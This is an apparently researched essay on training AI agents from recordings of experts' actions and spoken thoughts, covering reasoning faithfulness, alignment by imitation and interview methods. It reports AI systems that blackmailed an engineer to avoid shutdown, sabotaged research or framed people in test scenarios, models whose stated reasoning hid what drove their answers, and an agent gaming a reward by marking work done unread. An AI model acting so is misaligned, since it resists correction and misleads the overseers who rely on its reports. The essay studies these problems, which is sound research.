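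Even if models trained on machine-written reasoning did better in such a test, the result would depend on what the researchers measured. Any valid route to the answer will do in a mathematics exam, as will any route to the right page in some web tasks, so it doesn't matter whether a trace resembles anyone's thinking. An agent might complete more tasks after learning from a model's explanations and still ignore the £4,000 discrepancy that the analyst would have queried.

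## Does a model that states human reasons act on them?

Even if the analyst's stated reasons are her real ones, an agent trained on her recordings may write similar reasons before it acts but choose its actions in some other way. Researchers call a model's reasoning faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer or action.

### Learning the thought and the action separately

Training a model on thoughts and actions together, as in *Thought Cloning*, lets it use the thought to predict the action but doesn't require it to. If the situation alone predicts the action equally well, the model can get the same score without using the thought.

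Among the analyst's 72 discrepancies, all the small ones involved long-standing suppliers and all the large ones involved new suppliers. An agent could learn to write "too small to matter" whenever the sum is under £1,000, and separately learn to scroll on whenever the supplier is long-standing. It would reproduce every thought and action in the recordings, but given a £4,000 discrepancy from a supplier of twenty years, it would write that the sum needs a query and then scroll on.

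Another agent might learn to check the sum, write down its conclusion and act on what it wrote. The developer presumably wants this second agent, but both fit the recordings perfectly, so the developer has to change something to tell them apart.

### Two kinds of test

One way to test this is to alter the agent's reasoning and see whether the action changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with language models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes, rewording it or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the model probably didn't need the missing part. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, note that this early work found less faithful reasoning in larger models than in smaller ones.

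The other option is to alter a hidden influence and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Also in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern, much as the shoppers didn't mention the position of the stockings. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found similar problems with ordinary questions in 2025, according to *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

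An agent's actions can depend on its reasoning even if the reasoning leaves out something that influenced it. Suppose a familiar supplier's name leads the agent to write "too small to matter", and it scrolls on because it wrote that. Changing the text would change the action, but the text doesn't mention the supplier.

### Changing an agent's reasoning

A simpler check is whether an agent's thoughts match its actions. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, tested this on six agents that operate mobile phones, using another model to judge which action each thought implied. Depending on the agent and the benchmark, the agent took a wrong action after a thought that implied the right one on 2% to 22% of steps. It took the right action after a thought that implied a different one on 2% to 11% of steps.

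These figures are hard to interpret, because the judge agreed with human annotators on only 77% to 94% of the examples they checked. Its errors could account for much of the mismatch. The matching was also very strict. In one supposed mismatch, the agent wrote that it would click the back button in the corner of the screen, and then pressed the phone's own back key. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence that the agent acts on its stated reasons, since an agent that learned its thoughts and actions separately would usually match too.

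In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) ran a causal test of whether reasoning affects an agent's actions. Their agents had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. Occasional messages said that a file's lock had switched but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one, compared with about 2% with reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with an equally long string of dots gave no such benefit.

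Mouseli and Moayedi then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when given the reasoning it had written for the locked version. It moved the file in 43 of them when given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version. When they kept the reasoning fixed and changed the history instead, the decision changed in at most two pairs.

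This is strong evidence that the text influenced the action. But editing only the statements about the lock changed the agent's move in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the plan at the end of its reasoning more than the fact meant to justify it. An accounts agent like this might scroll on even after someone changed "the gap is £310" to "the gap is £31,000" in its reasoning, as long as the last line still proposed scrolling on. This is a serious shortcoming if a developer wants an agent to act for the analyst's reasons.

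*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a similar effect with a larger transplant. The experiment used 396 pairs of decisions that had led to different actions, and combined the prompt from one decision with the opening of the reasoning from the other. On average, the agents gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action from the decision that supplied the prompt.

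*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports less encouraging results for a robot-control model. Deleting the model's reasoning changed its gripper commands 18.6% of the time, and replacing it with gibberish changed them 22.2% of the time, so the text had some influence. But when the experimenters edited particular claims, such as whether the robot was holding an object, the actions did not change in the way the new claims implied. The model had already been trained with reinforcement learning meant to tie its actions more closely to its reasoning.

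### What training on demonstrations changes

Liu and colleagues tested agents before and after they learned from demonstrations, which none of the experiments above did. The demonstrations were successful attempts by GPT-5.4 at household tasks, science experiments and tasks that involve calling software functions. Each demonstration contained reasoning followed by an action. At several points in training, the researchers let the agent reason before acting, then made it act immediately in the same situation.

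Throughout training, the agent did better when it reasoned before acting, but its choices with and without reasoning improved at about the same rate. It was therefore learning to choose well without the reasoning, even though reasoning always came before the action in training. When Liu and colleagues inserted reasoning that supported a different action, agents that had trained longer were also more likely to keep their original choice.

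That resistance isn't necessarily a fault, since the inserted reasoning came from a randomly chosen situation and a sensible agent might well ignore it. But together with the parallel improvement, the resistance suggests that training strengthened the direct route from situation to action.

Liu and colleagues think this happens partly because an agent's prompt is so long. It contains the instructions, the history and the latest observation, and it received nearly 80% of the model's attention when the model predicted an action. (Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next prediction.) During training, one part of the correction that reaches each piece of text is proportional to its weight:

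correction to piece i = αᵢ × δ

Here αᵢ is the attention weight and δ is the error signal from the action. Most of this correction therefore goes to the prompt. On mathematics and medical questions, which have short prompts, answers given with and without reasoning did not become noticeably more alike during training.

Recordings of office work resemble the long prompts, because the analyst's "three hundred and ten, charges, fine" is only a few words beside a screen full of accounts and a history of earlier steps. An agent may therefore learn even less from those words about how to act.

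Liu and colleagues partly remedied the problem by training the agent to predict only the reasoning, not the action, on a random 30% of the training examples. This raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.55 to 0.63 on the household tasks, from 0.25 to 0.27 on the science tasks and from 0.58 to 0.62 on function calling. Agents trained this way didn't become more resistant to inserted reasoning.

Lobo and colleagues measured faithfulness before and after fine-tuning by cutting models' reasoning short or replacing part of it with filler. Fine-tuning on medical or common-sense questions generally made Llama-3-8B's reasoning less faithful, while GPT-4's barely changed. The training data contained only questions and answers, except for a set of school maths problems with worked steps. The Llama model trained on that set produced more faithful reasoning than those trained on answers alone. Written steps may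 therefore help, but the difference in subject could also explain the result.

Attempts to train models for faithfulness have had modest results. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on examples selected for faithful reasoning helped GPT-3.5 on some tests but made Llama-3-8B worse. On one dataset, the gain in faithfulness came with a drop of about 20% in accuracy. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) found that improving a model's score on one faithfulness test did little for its scores on others. In one case, training on the inserted-mistakes test raised the score on that test by 0.036 and lowered the score on the rewording test by 0.019.

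None of this work used experts' narration, so it is unknown whether training on real think-alouds makes an agent's reasoning more or less faithful.

### The form of a derivation

A model might learn to write in the style of someone working through a problem without learning how that person solves it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, investigated this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on just ten worked solutions. Another model wrote the solutions, in the step-by-step form that people use. The table gives the average score on five mathematics tests:

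| Ten training examples | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.8 |
| Correct solutions | 64.0 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 |
| Solutions with the steps shuffled | 52.4 |
| Solutions with garbled text | 51.6 |
| Solutions to the wrong problems | 46.7 |
| Final answers only | 8.3 |

Ten examples can't teach a model much mathematics, and wrong answers did almost no harm. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from imitating the format. This is plausible for the correct and incorrect solutions, but the mismatched solutions had the right format and produced only about a third of the improvement, which suggests that content mattered too.

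The gains also depended on the model. Ten examples barely helped the weaker DeepSeek-Math-7B, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B scored 59.2% both before and after. The format probably helped most with models that could already do the mathematics but didn't reliably write out the steps. The 8.3% fits this explanation, because training on bare answers would discourage the model from writing steps it needed. So a model can learn the form of a derivation from demonstrations and still depend on the steps it writes.

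In other cases, the content of the reasoning hardly seems to matter. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example gave a standard search program's log, then the path, so the researchers could check every line of the models' reasoning. Models trained on logs swapped between mazes learned to write logs that were invalid for the maze they were solving. They still found paths about as well as models trained on the right logs, and did better on unfamiliar types of maze.

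These models had no other training, so nothing had taught them to connect the logs with the paths. Qwen3-8B had already learned from a lot of text in which reasoning leads to a conclusion, which may be why it followed swapped reasoning in the locked-file task. Training on demonstrations could strengthen or weaken such a connection. If the thoughts recorded beside the analyst's actions often have little to do with those actions, an agent can learn to write thoughts and ignore them when it acts.

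### When the reasoning disappears

Fine-tuning can also stop a model from writing its reasoning at all. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, trained four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions. The training answers included short explanations but had nothing in the separate section where these models normally reason before answering.

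By the end, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B never produced a complete reasoning section on chemistry questions. Their accuracy had still risen to between 50% and 57%, so a developer who checked only the answers would have considered the result a success.

The loss of reasoning spread to other subjects. On school maths, Qwen3-8B still produced complete reasoning for 60% of problems and got 98% of those right. Its overall accuracy was 80%, so it must have got about 53% of the rest right. Some of the rest may have been harder problems, but the gap suggests that losing the reasoning lowered accuracy.

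Small details of the training format greatly affected how often models kept their reasoning. Llama-R1-8B kept its reasoning on 71% of chemistry questions when the training examples contained an empty reasoning section, and on none when they left the section out. Twist and colleagues often preserved more reasoning by not training the model to reproduce the empty section. Adding reasoning written by GPT-5-mini kept the rate near 100% for Llama-R1-8B but reduced it to 24% for Olmo-3-7B, from about 60% after ordinary fine-tuning.

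Twist and colleagues measured only whether the reasoning was present, not whether it was faithful, and they didn't test agents. But fine-tuning a reasoning model on silent recordings gives it thousands of examples of acting without writing anything first, and the agent may learn to do the same.

A model may still write out its reasoning after fine-tuning, but that reasoning can become useless. In an example from Lobo and colleagues, a fine-tuned Llama model asked to diagnose a man with a painful eye wrote step after step saying little more than that he had pain or blurry vision and that this was serious.

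### Routine steps and difficult ones

The best reply to doubts that a model acts on its stated reasons is that some tasks are too hard for it to do without writing out intermediate results. If it needs those results to choose an action, the text has to affect the action.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found this pattern in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They trained a small classifier to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through its reasoning. They also used another model to check whether the text so far had reached an answer. On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the classifier could often predict the answer from the start, well before the text revealed it. On harder graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer emerged in the text and in its internal activity at about the same rate. GPT-OSS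 showed a smaller difference between the two tests.

Stopping the models once the classifier was confident cut the text by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. Much of the writing on the easy questions therefore did not help the models reach the answer, even though it read like someone still deciding.

How difficult a task is also depends on the model. On MMLU, the answer was predictable much earlier for the full DeepSeek-R1 than for a version with 1.5 billion parameters. As agents improve, they will probably be able to do more of a long task without relying on what they write.

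The locked-file experiments complicate this account. Fresh reasoning helped Qwen3-8B respond to changes. On a scale where 1 means always adjusting correctly to a switched lock and 0 means no adjustment on balance, it scored 0.07 without fresh reasoning and 0.33 with it, when it could also see its earlier notes. But when it acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 attempts on locked log files involved files whose last stated setting was "locked" and hadn't changed since, so those steps didn't look hard. When a correct table of every lock was placed just before the command, 32% of attempts still hit a locked file, compared with 6% with the agent's own reasoning. The reasoning seems to have helped the agent apply the rule as well as work out which files were locked.

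In the analyst's task, the text is most likely to matter at steps like action 203, where an agent has to connect the director's payment with several other documents. But people tend to say less when work gets hard, so her recording may contain the fewest thoughts at those steps. At action 58, an agent could learn from the look of the page to scroll past the £310, and add "too small to matter" because she usually said something like it. Much of her judgement about what to ignore is in quick steps like that one.

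## What follows for aligning agents by imitation?

Companies record experts mainly to make agents more capable, but some researchers have hoped that imitation could also make AI systems safer. Aligning an AI system means getting it to act as the people responsible for it intend, even when nobody is checking. An agent that imitated careful people would presumably do only the kinds of things careful people do. If it also wrote down its reasons as it worked, people could read them and step in when they were bad.

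### An agent that does what you would do

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the simplest version in *Against mimicry*. A "copycat" predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". The analyst wouldn't scheme to take over the lender's computers, so an accurate copy of her wouldn't either, and nobody would need to list everything it must avoid.

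In *Imitation and justification*, Christiano suggested that an AI should imitate people's justifications along with their actions. His example is the board game Go, where a single distant stone can decide a long chase called a "ladder". A machine that watches many games in which nobody plays the ladder out will have trouble learning from the moves alone why that stone mattered, but a player's comment can point it out. Justifications would also help people find the cause of a mistake. For instance, the machine might explain a bad move by calling a group of stones dead when it is alive.

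Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make the more ambitious argument that an AI very good at imitating people would probably not take total control over humanity and let it die out. They reason that no human has ever gained such control, and very few would let humanity die out if they had it, so an AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person.

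Cohen and Hutter also reply to six counterarguments. One is that a good predictor has to decide what to think about, so it may contain a part that pursues accurate predictions as a goal, and that part might seize the world's computers to predict better. They answer that this part's choices have only ever had visible effects inside the prediction program. The simplest theory it could form is that its choices affect nothing else, so it would have no reason to try to influence the outside world.

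The argument covers only the risk of human extinction from systems that imitate people well. An agent could fully meet its conditions and still approve fraudulent financial accounts.

### Paying people to write down their thoughts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, tried to collect human thoughts for training. MIRI (2021) announced what became known as the Visible Thoughts Project, in which writers would create text adventures, games where a player types actions and a "dungeon master" replies with the next part of the story. The writers would also write the dungeon master's thoughts. In MIRI's sample, the player hears a shout at a school of magic. The thoughts establish that a fire mage called Morven has just seen a zombie, and that the player's roommate recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The roommate therefore says he hopes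 nobody is about to set the school on fire.

MIRI wanted thoughts that helped to produce the story, not explanations added afterwards. If the training worked, an observer could predict the story from the model's thoughts, and changing a thought would change what happened next. MIRI chose fiction because language models were already good at it, and because an unusually introspective author might be able to write down how they chose the next passage.

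The plan shows how expensive such data can be. Each story would have about 1,000 steps, with around 250 words of thoughts per step. A hundred stories would total about 30 million words and take roughly 20 years of authors' time. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories and $1 million for the next hundred. Even so, Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for alignment plans that relied on readable thoughts, and mainly wanted evidence about whether they were possible.

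MIRI closed the project in May 2024. It had hoped to get a new kind of dataset and to find someone who could build an organisation to produce it, but MIRI (2024) reported that "neither hope played out". The field had also changed, so data that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful in 2024. The closure is evidence that human thoughts are slow and difficult to collect, but it provides little evidence about whether training on them would have worked.

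### What the hope depends on

The hope of aligning agents by imitation rests on several assumptions:

- The people in the recordings behave well, even under pressure.
- The agent does what they would do in situations the recordings don't cover.
- The agent acts on the reasons it writes, and people can tell whether those reasons are good.
- Later training doesn't undo any of this.

Only the assumption about new situations requires something like the analyst's true decision process. For routine accounts that resemble the recorded ones, copying what she did is enough. If the agent writes "this gap is too small to affect the loan" and scrolls on for that reason, a supervisor can check the reasoning, even if the analyst had been thinking about bank charges. The supervisor needs the reason to be sound and the agent to act on it, but training on thoughts and actions together doesn't guarantee this.

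An expert's stated reasons may be better to learn from than her real ones. Suppose the analyst says she chooses which companies to query by the size of the discrepancy, but she is really more suspicious of companies with untidy files. An agent that did choose by size would be fairer than she is. But the recordings also contain her actions, and an agent trained on both could learn to query the untidy companies and give size as the reason, which would mislead anyone relying on its reasons. To prevent this, the developer would have to change the actions to fit the stated reasons, and the agent would then no longer be imitating her.

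### When the agent can't do what the person does

Christiano thought the copycat idea was "ultimately seriously flawed", because people and machines have different abilities. *Against mimicry* gives the example of a person who teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person does.

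With behavioural cloning, the robot's average score per attempt would be:

0.95 × log p(stack quickly) + 0.05 × log p(knock over)

The robot can't stack quickly, so it can improve only the second term. It scores best by knocking the blocks over every time. The developer would prefer it to stack them slowly, but the person never stacks slowly.

Office agents could have the same problem. Suppose the analyst settles 19 out of 20 odd payments by phoning the company, and ignores the other one. An agent without a phone can copy her only by ignoring odd payments. It should email the company instead, but her recordings don't show that because she never needed to do it.

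In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposed that the person should do the task in a way the AI can copy. An evaluator program tries to tell the person's work from the AI's, and both try to fool it, but the person must always complete the task properly. A person stacking blocks would therefore learn to do it slowly, and the analyst would send emails instead of phoning. These demonstrations would be better training data, though a less accurate record of how people normally work. The method fails if the person and the AI share no way of doing the task, as when one can only walk and the other can only crawl.

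Christiano also proposed that an AI could choose whichever action a person would rate most highly after careful thought. The analyst could then reject actions she would never have demonstrated, and the developer wouldn't need to know how she judged them. But she has to understand what she is rating. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* describes an imagined AI that proposes to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A copy of today's human supervisor couldn't judge that plan because the supervisor doesn't know what it means.

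### An agent that asks

The analyst's recordings fit two rules, one based on the size of a discrepancy and one based on how long the lender's customer has used the supplier. An agent that can't tell which is right could ask her when it matters. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, worked out a precise way to do this. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person. For each possible action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives:

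P(agent takes action a) = the minimum of P(person takes a) across the plausible models

These minimums can add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask the person to act. Suppose each rule predicts the analyst's choice with 95% confidence:

| Discrepancy with a long-standing supplier | Size rule: she queries it | Supplier rule: she queries it | Agent queries it | Agent scrolls on | Agent asks her |
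|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £310 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| £4,000 | 95% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The agent handles the £310 discrepancy by itself and usually hands over the £4,000 one. It learns from how the analyst chooses to deal with a discrepancy, so she doesn't have to explain her rule or predict what she would do in an imaginary case.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if something would be very unlikely with the person in charge, there is also a limit on how likely it can be with the imitator in charge. They also prove that the imitator asks for help less and less often. They illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients by intuition. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent and asked for help about 487 times per run on average. Many of the steps in each run needed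 no recommendation, and no client left.

The proof, like Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning, assumes that one of the candidate models of the person is correct. The simulation was designed to meet that assumption, but a real analyst may not match any of the candidates. The exact method is also impractical for complicated models of a person, so a real agent would need an approximation, and the proof might not hold for the approximation.

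### What the analyst never does

Much of what makes a person trustworthy is what she doesn't do. Suppose that at action 203, while the analyst is looking into the payment to a director, the company's shared folder also gives access to the director's private email. She might find the explanation there in a minute, but she opens the three accounting documents and writes to the company instead. Nothing in the recording indicates that she decided against reading the email.

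A demonstrator who leaves a folder unopened may have thought it would be wrong to open it, worried about getting caught, or never noticed it. Most recordings will include no such folder, and then we can't tell from her behaviour whether she would open one.

Having demonstrators think aloud may not help either. Someone who would never read a stranger's email doesn't usually consider it, so even a complete record of her thoughts might not contain a reason for leaving it unread. Her restraint is still part of her decision process, because it would determine what she did if she were tempted.

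An action's absence from the recordings is also weak evidence that it is rare. If something never happens in n independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Fifty recordings like the analyst's contain 12,000 actions, so an action that never appears in them could still have a rate of about one in 4,000. If a thousand agents each did a 240-action check every day, that rate would mean about 60 such actions a day.

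An agent built on a language model would probably do much better than this, because the model was trained on a lot of text about privacy. But the agent's restraint would then come mostly from that earlier training rather than from the recordings.

### Training on behaviour and reasons

Since recordings rarely show why someone held back, developers have tried teaching the reasons directly. One influential early method is OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), used for its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI gave a model a request and its written safety rules, and had it reason about which rules applied before answering. It then removed the rules from the prompt and trained the model on the reasoning and answers, so that the model would learn to recall the rules. After that, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a scoring model that had access to the rules.

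OpenAI argued that a model trained only on examples of good answers has to work out the standard for itself, and may get it wrong. This is the same problem as choosing between the analyst's two possible rules. o1 did much better than the older GPT-4o on safety tests, but the two models differed in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the reasons contributed.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that. Earlier research at Anthropic had found that AI models sometimes misbehaved in fictional scenarios that tempted them to, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the assistant did not misbehave. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three other scenarios, involving blackmail,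 sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size (millions of tokens) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22 |
| Good behaviour | 30 | 15 |
| Good behaviour with more ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3 |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

Training on good behaviour alone reduced misbehaviour by only about a third, even though every example showed the assistant resisting a temptation much like those in the test. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to teach restraint with recordings that leave out the reasoning. In the examples that worked better, the assistant tended to discuss why the tempting option was wrong instead of ignoring it.

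However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. The researchers got responses with more ethical reasoning by temporarily instructing the model to be transparent, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people. In one of these responses, the assistant also planned to document an unfair decision and object to it openly. The examples may therefore have taught better conduct as well as better explanations. A cleaner test would be to train one model on these responses and another on the same responses with the reasons deleted.

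The results for advice suggest that good reasons can carry over to quite different situations. In that data, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only discussed it, but training on the data improved the model's behaviour when it could act for itself. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

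Training on scenarios close to the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios.

Other work gives some support to teaching reasons. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports that models trained only to refuse harmful requests relied on superficial cues, while models trained to reason from guidelines coped better with new kinds of attack. The reasons may not need to be elaborate. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which simple reasoning made models about as safe as elaborate reasoning did.

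Adding reasons doesn't always help, though. On tests of language understanding, *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found only one way of training with reasons that consistently beat training on the correct answers alone. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found that reasons helped considerably on some difficult tasks, but on simpler ones they helped less or even distracted the model. A developer might therefore get more from explaining the decision about the director's email than from explaining each routine scroll.

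In both OpenAI's method and Anthropic's experiments, models wrote the reasons from principles that people had written, without recordings of experts resisting temptation. The lender could similarly write a rule such as "use only documents supplied for this check" and have a model produce varied cases in which an agent explains why it follows the rule. This could work even if nobody knows what the analyst thinks about private email.

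### People are flawed too

Even a perfect copy of a person may not be safe. A contributor to the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that people, and therefore imitations of them, could behave badly in extreme or unusual circumstances. An imitation might be in unusual circumstances all the time. An honest analyst who checks one company's accounts has little power, but thousands of copies of her working day and night could decide which companies in a country get loans. Nobody has recorded how she behaves with that much influence.

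In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad raise a more basic doubt. They note that some people are sociopaths or sadists, and say it is "far from obvious" that AI systems should be aligned with human preferences at all.

Developers can address part of this by choosing whom to record and discarding bad examples. They can also train on the principles people endorse after careful thought, which are often better than the way those people behave. But someone still has to choose the people and the principles, so imitation doesn't remove the need to decide what good conduct is. Copying an expert is most useful where developers agree that she does the job well but can't write down how, such as when she spots a suspicious payment. It is less useful for restraint, which people can often state as a rule even if they sometimes break it.

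### After reinforcement learning

When reinforcement learning follows imitation, it can reward actions that no demonstrator would have taken. Suppose an accounts agent gets a point for every discrepancy it marks as resolved. The analyst it learned to imitate never marks one without reading it, but the agent would score well by marking them all unread.

A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty when the agent's behaviour moves away from that of the model trained by imitation. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain why this may not be enough. In unfamiliar situations, a sensible imitator can't be sure what the person would do, so it gives some probability to actions she would never take. The usual penalty for always taking an action is:

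penalty = log(1 / p)

Here p is the probability the imitator gives to the action. If p is one in a thousand, the penalty is about 6.9. If p is one in a million, the penalty only doubles, to about 13.8. A large enough reward could outweigh either. If the developer could calculate the penalty from the analyst's own probabilities instead of the imitator's, p would be zero and the penalty infinite.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealised imitator, this problem shrinks extremely slowly as training data grows, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. They also used reinforcement learning on a real language model and found that it exploited the imitator's uncertainty, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They propose measuring the penalty against an imitator that asks for help. If any plausible model of the analyst rules out an action, that imitator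 gives it a probability of zero, and the penalty keeps the agent from taking it.

Evidence also suggests that post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text, makes models less like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predicted people's responses in hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Models predicted these responses less well after training to follow instructions (by 0.11 standard deviations on average) and after training to reason (by 0.14). In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

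These effects are small, and some of the change may be welcome, since developers want models to avoid human errors in reasoning. The change also isn't inevitable, as Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's responses in some of the experiments, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments it hadn't trained on. These results don't directly measure safety, because a model can become less like people at choosing between gambles without becoming more willing to read private email.

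Kutasov and colleagues have more direct evidence on what survives reinforcement learning. They first trained versions of a smaller Claude model on documents about its constitution, in some cases adding examples of good conduct. The versions that behaved better than an ordinary one before reinforcement learning still did afterwards. This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating, as the accounts agent's would.

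Models trained to imitate reasoning can also keep old bad habits. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small models on stronger models' reasoning about safety. The small models learned to reason in a similar way but still gave some harmful answers, often after reasoning about the request. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had drawn a harmful answer on a single try got a safe one more than half the time. The harmful answers also tended to resemble the model's internal activity from before the safety training, so the old behaviour had apparently remained available alongside the new reasoning. Choosing the answer that resembled that earlier activity least cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests, and by 22% to 48% in models also trained with reinforcement learning.

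Reinforcement learning can also make an agent's stated reasons less useful to a supervisor. If the reward depends on what the agent writes in its chain of thought, the agent may learn to write reasoning that scores well, even if that reasoning doesn't reflect what determines its actions. Developers can avoid this by scoring only the actions, but Anthropic accidentally exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

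## How can recordings capture more, and how would one check?

Companies mostly collect silent recordings or recordings in which experts explain their work to an audience. Researchers who study skilled work have other procedures, some of which a developer could add to a screen recording with little more than a microphone and an interviewer. All of these procedures take up the expert's time, and the developer still has to check what she says.

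### Talking without explaining

The easiest change is to the instructions. A developer following Ericsson and Simon would ask the analyst only to think aloud, not to explain each step. She would first practise on something unrelated, such as multiplying 24 by 36 aloud, until she stopped describing her method and just said the numbers. If she went quiet during the real task, the only prompt would be "keep talking", because asking "why did you do that?" would call for an explanation.

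This captures her comparisons in words at about the moment she makes them. It takes a few minutes of practice and slows her down a little. The main risk is reading too much into her silences, such as the one before she closes the stock file at action 176. The developer should also record some sessions without speech, to check that she opens the same kinds of documents when nobody has asked her to talk.

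### Watching the replay

The analyst could also work silently and then comment on a replay. *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis* (Skinner, Diller and colleagues, 2018) mentions a "play-by-play" review in which people comment on their own recording or someone else's. A colleague could watch the analyst's replay and try to guess her reasons, which would allow Nisbett and Wilson's comparison.

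The interviewer has to decide where to pause the recording. For *Medical students’ thought process while solving problems*, researchers in Korea filmed six exam performances, cut each video into 20 equal segments and asked the student about their thoughts after each one. In a ten-minute exam, a segment lasted 30 seconds. With fixed pauses, the interviewer gives the scroll at action 58 as much attention as the query at action 203. But a six-hour session would have 720 segments of that length, so a developer would have to pick a sample, preferably at random.

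People watching a replay may also infer their reasons from the screen instead of remembering them. The interviewer can reduce this risk by pausing the replay before the result of an action appears, and by accepting "I don't remember" as an answer.

Showing experts a recording can bring out a lot of reasoning, but the results are easy to misread. In *Dissecting Cardiac Surgery*, Dias, Zenati and colleagues filmed one coronary bypass operation and edited it into 14 clips, one for each step. They showed the clips to three surgeons, three anaesthesiologists and three perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine. After each clip, they asked what decisions the step required, what could go wrong and how to prevent it. The interviews took 16 hours in total and produced 137 "cognitive processes": 33 decision points, 23 critical communications, 43 pitfalls and 38 strategies. All nine experts mentioned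 the decision about when to take the patient off the heart-lung machine.

However, everyone watched the same operation and answered questions about how they usually work. The 33 decision points therefore describe bypass operations in general, not the experts' memories of decisions they had just made. The same method could produce a very good checklist for reviewing a furniture maker's accounts, but it wouldn't show why the analyst scrolled past the £310.

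### Going over one incident four times

The critical decision method is an interview about a single real event that was out of the ordinary. According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed it in 1988 while working with commanders who direct firefighters. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, describe four passes through the event:

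1. The expert chooses an incident in which they made the decisions, and tells the story from start to finish without interruption.
2. The interviewer tells the story back, the expert corrects it, and together they draw a timeline with the turning points.
3. They return to the turning points with prepared questions, called probes. What were you looking at? How did you know to trust the information? Were you following a standard rule? Did you consider doing anything else, and why didn't you?
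4. The interviewer asks what might have happened if things had been different.

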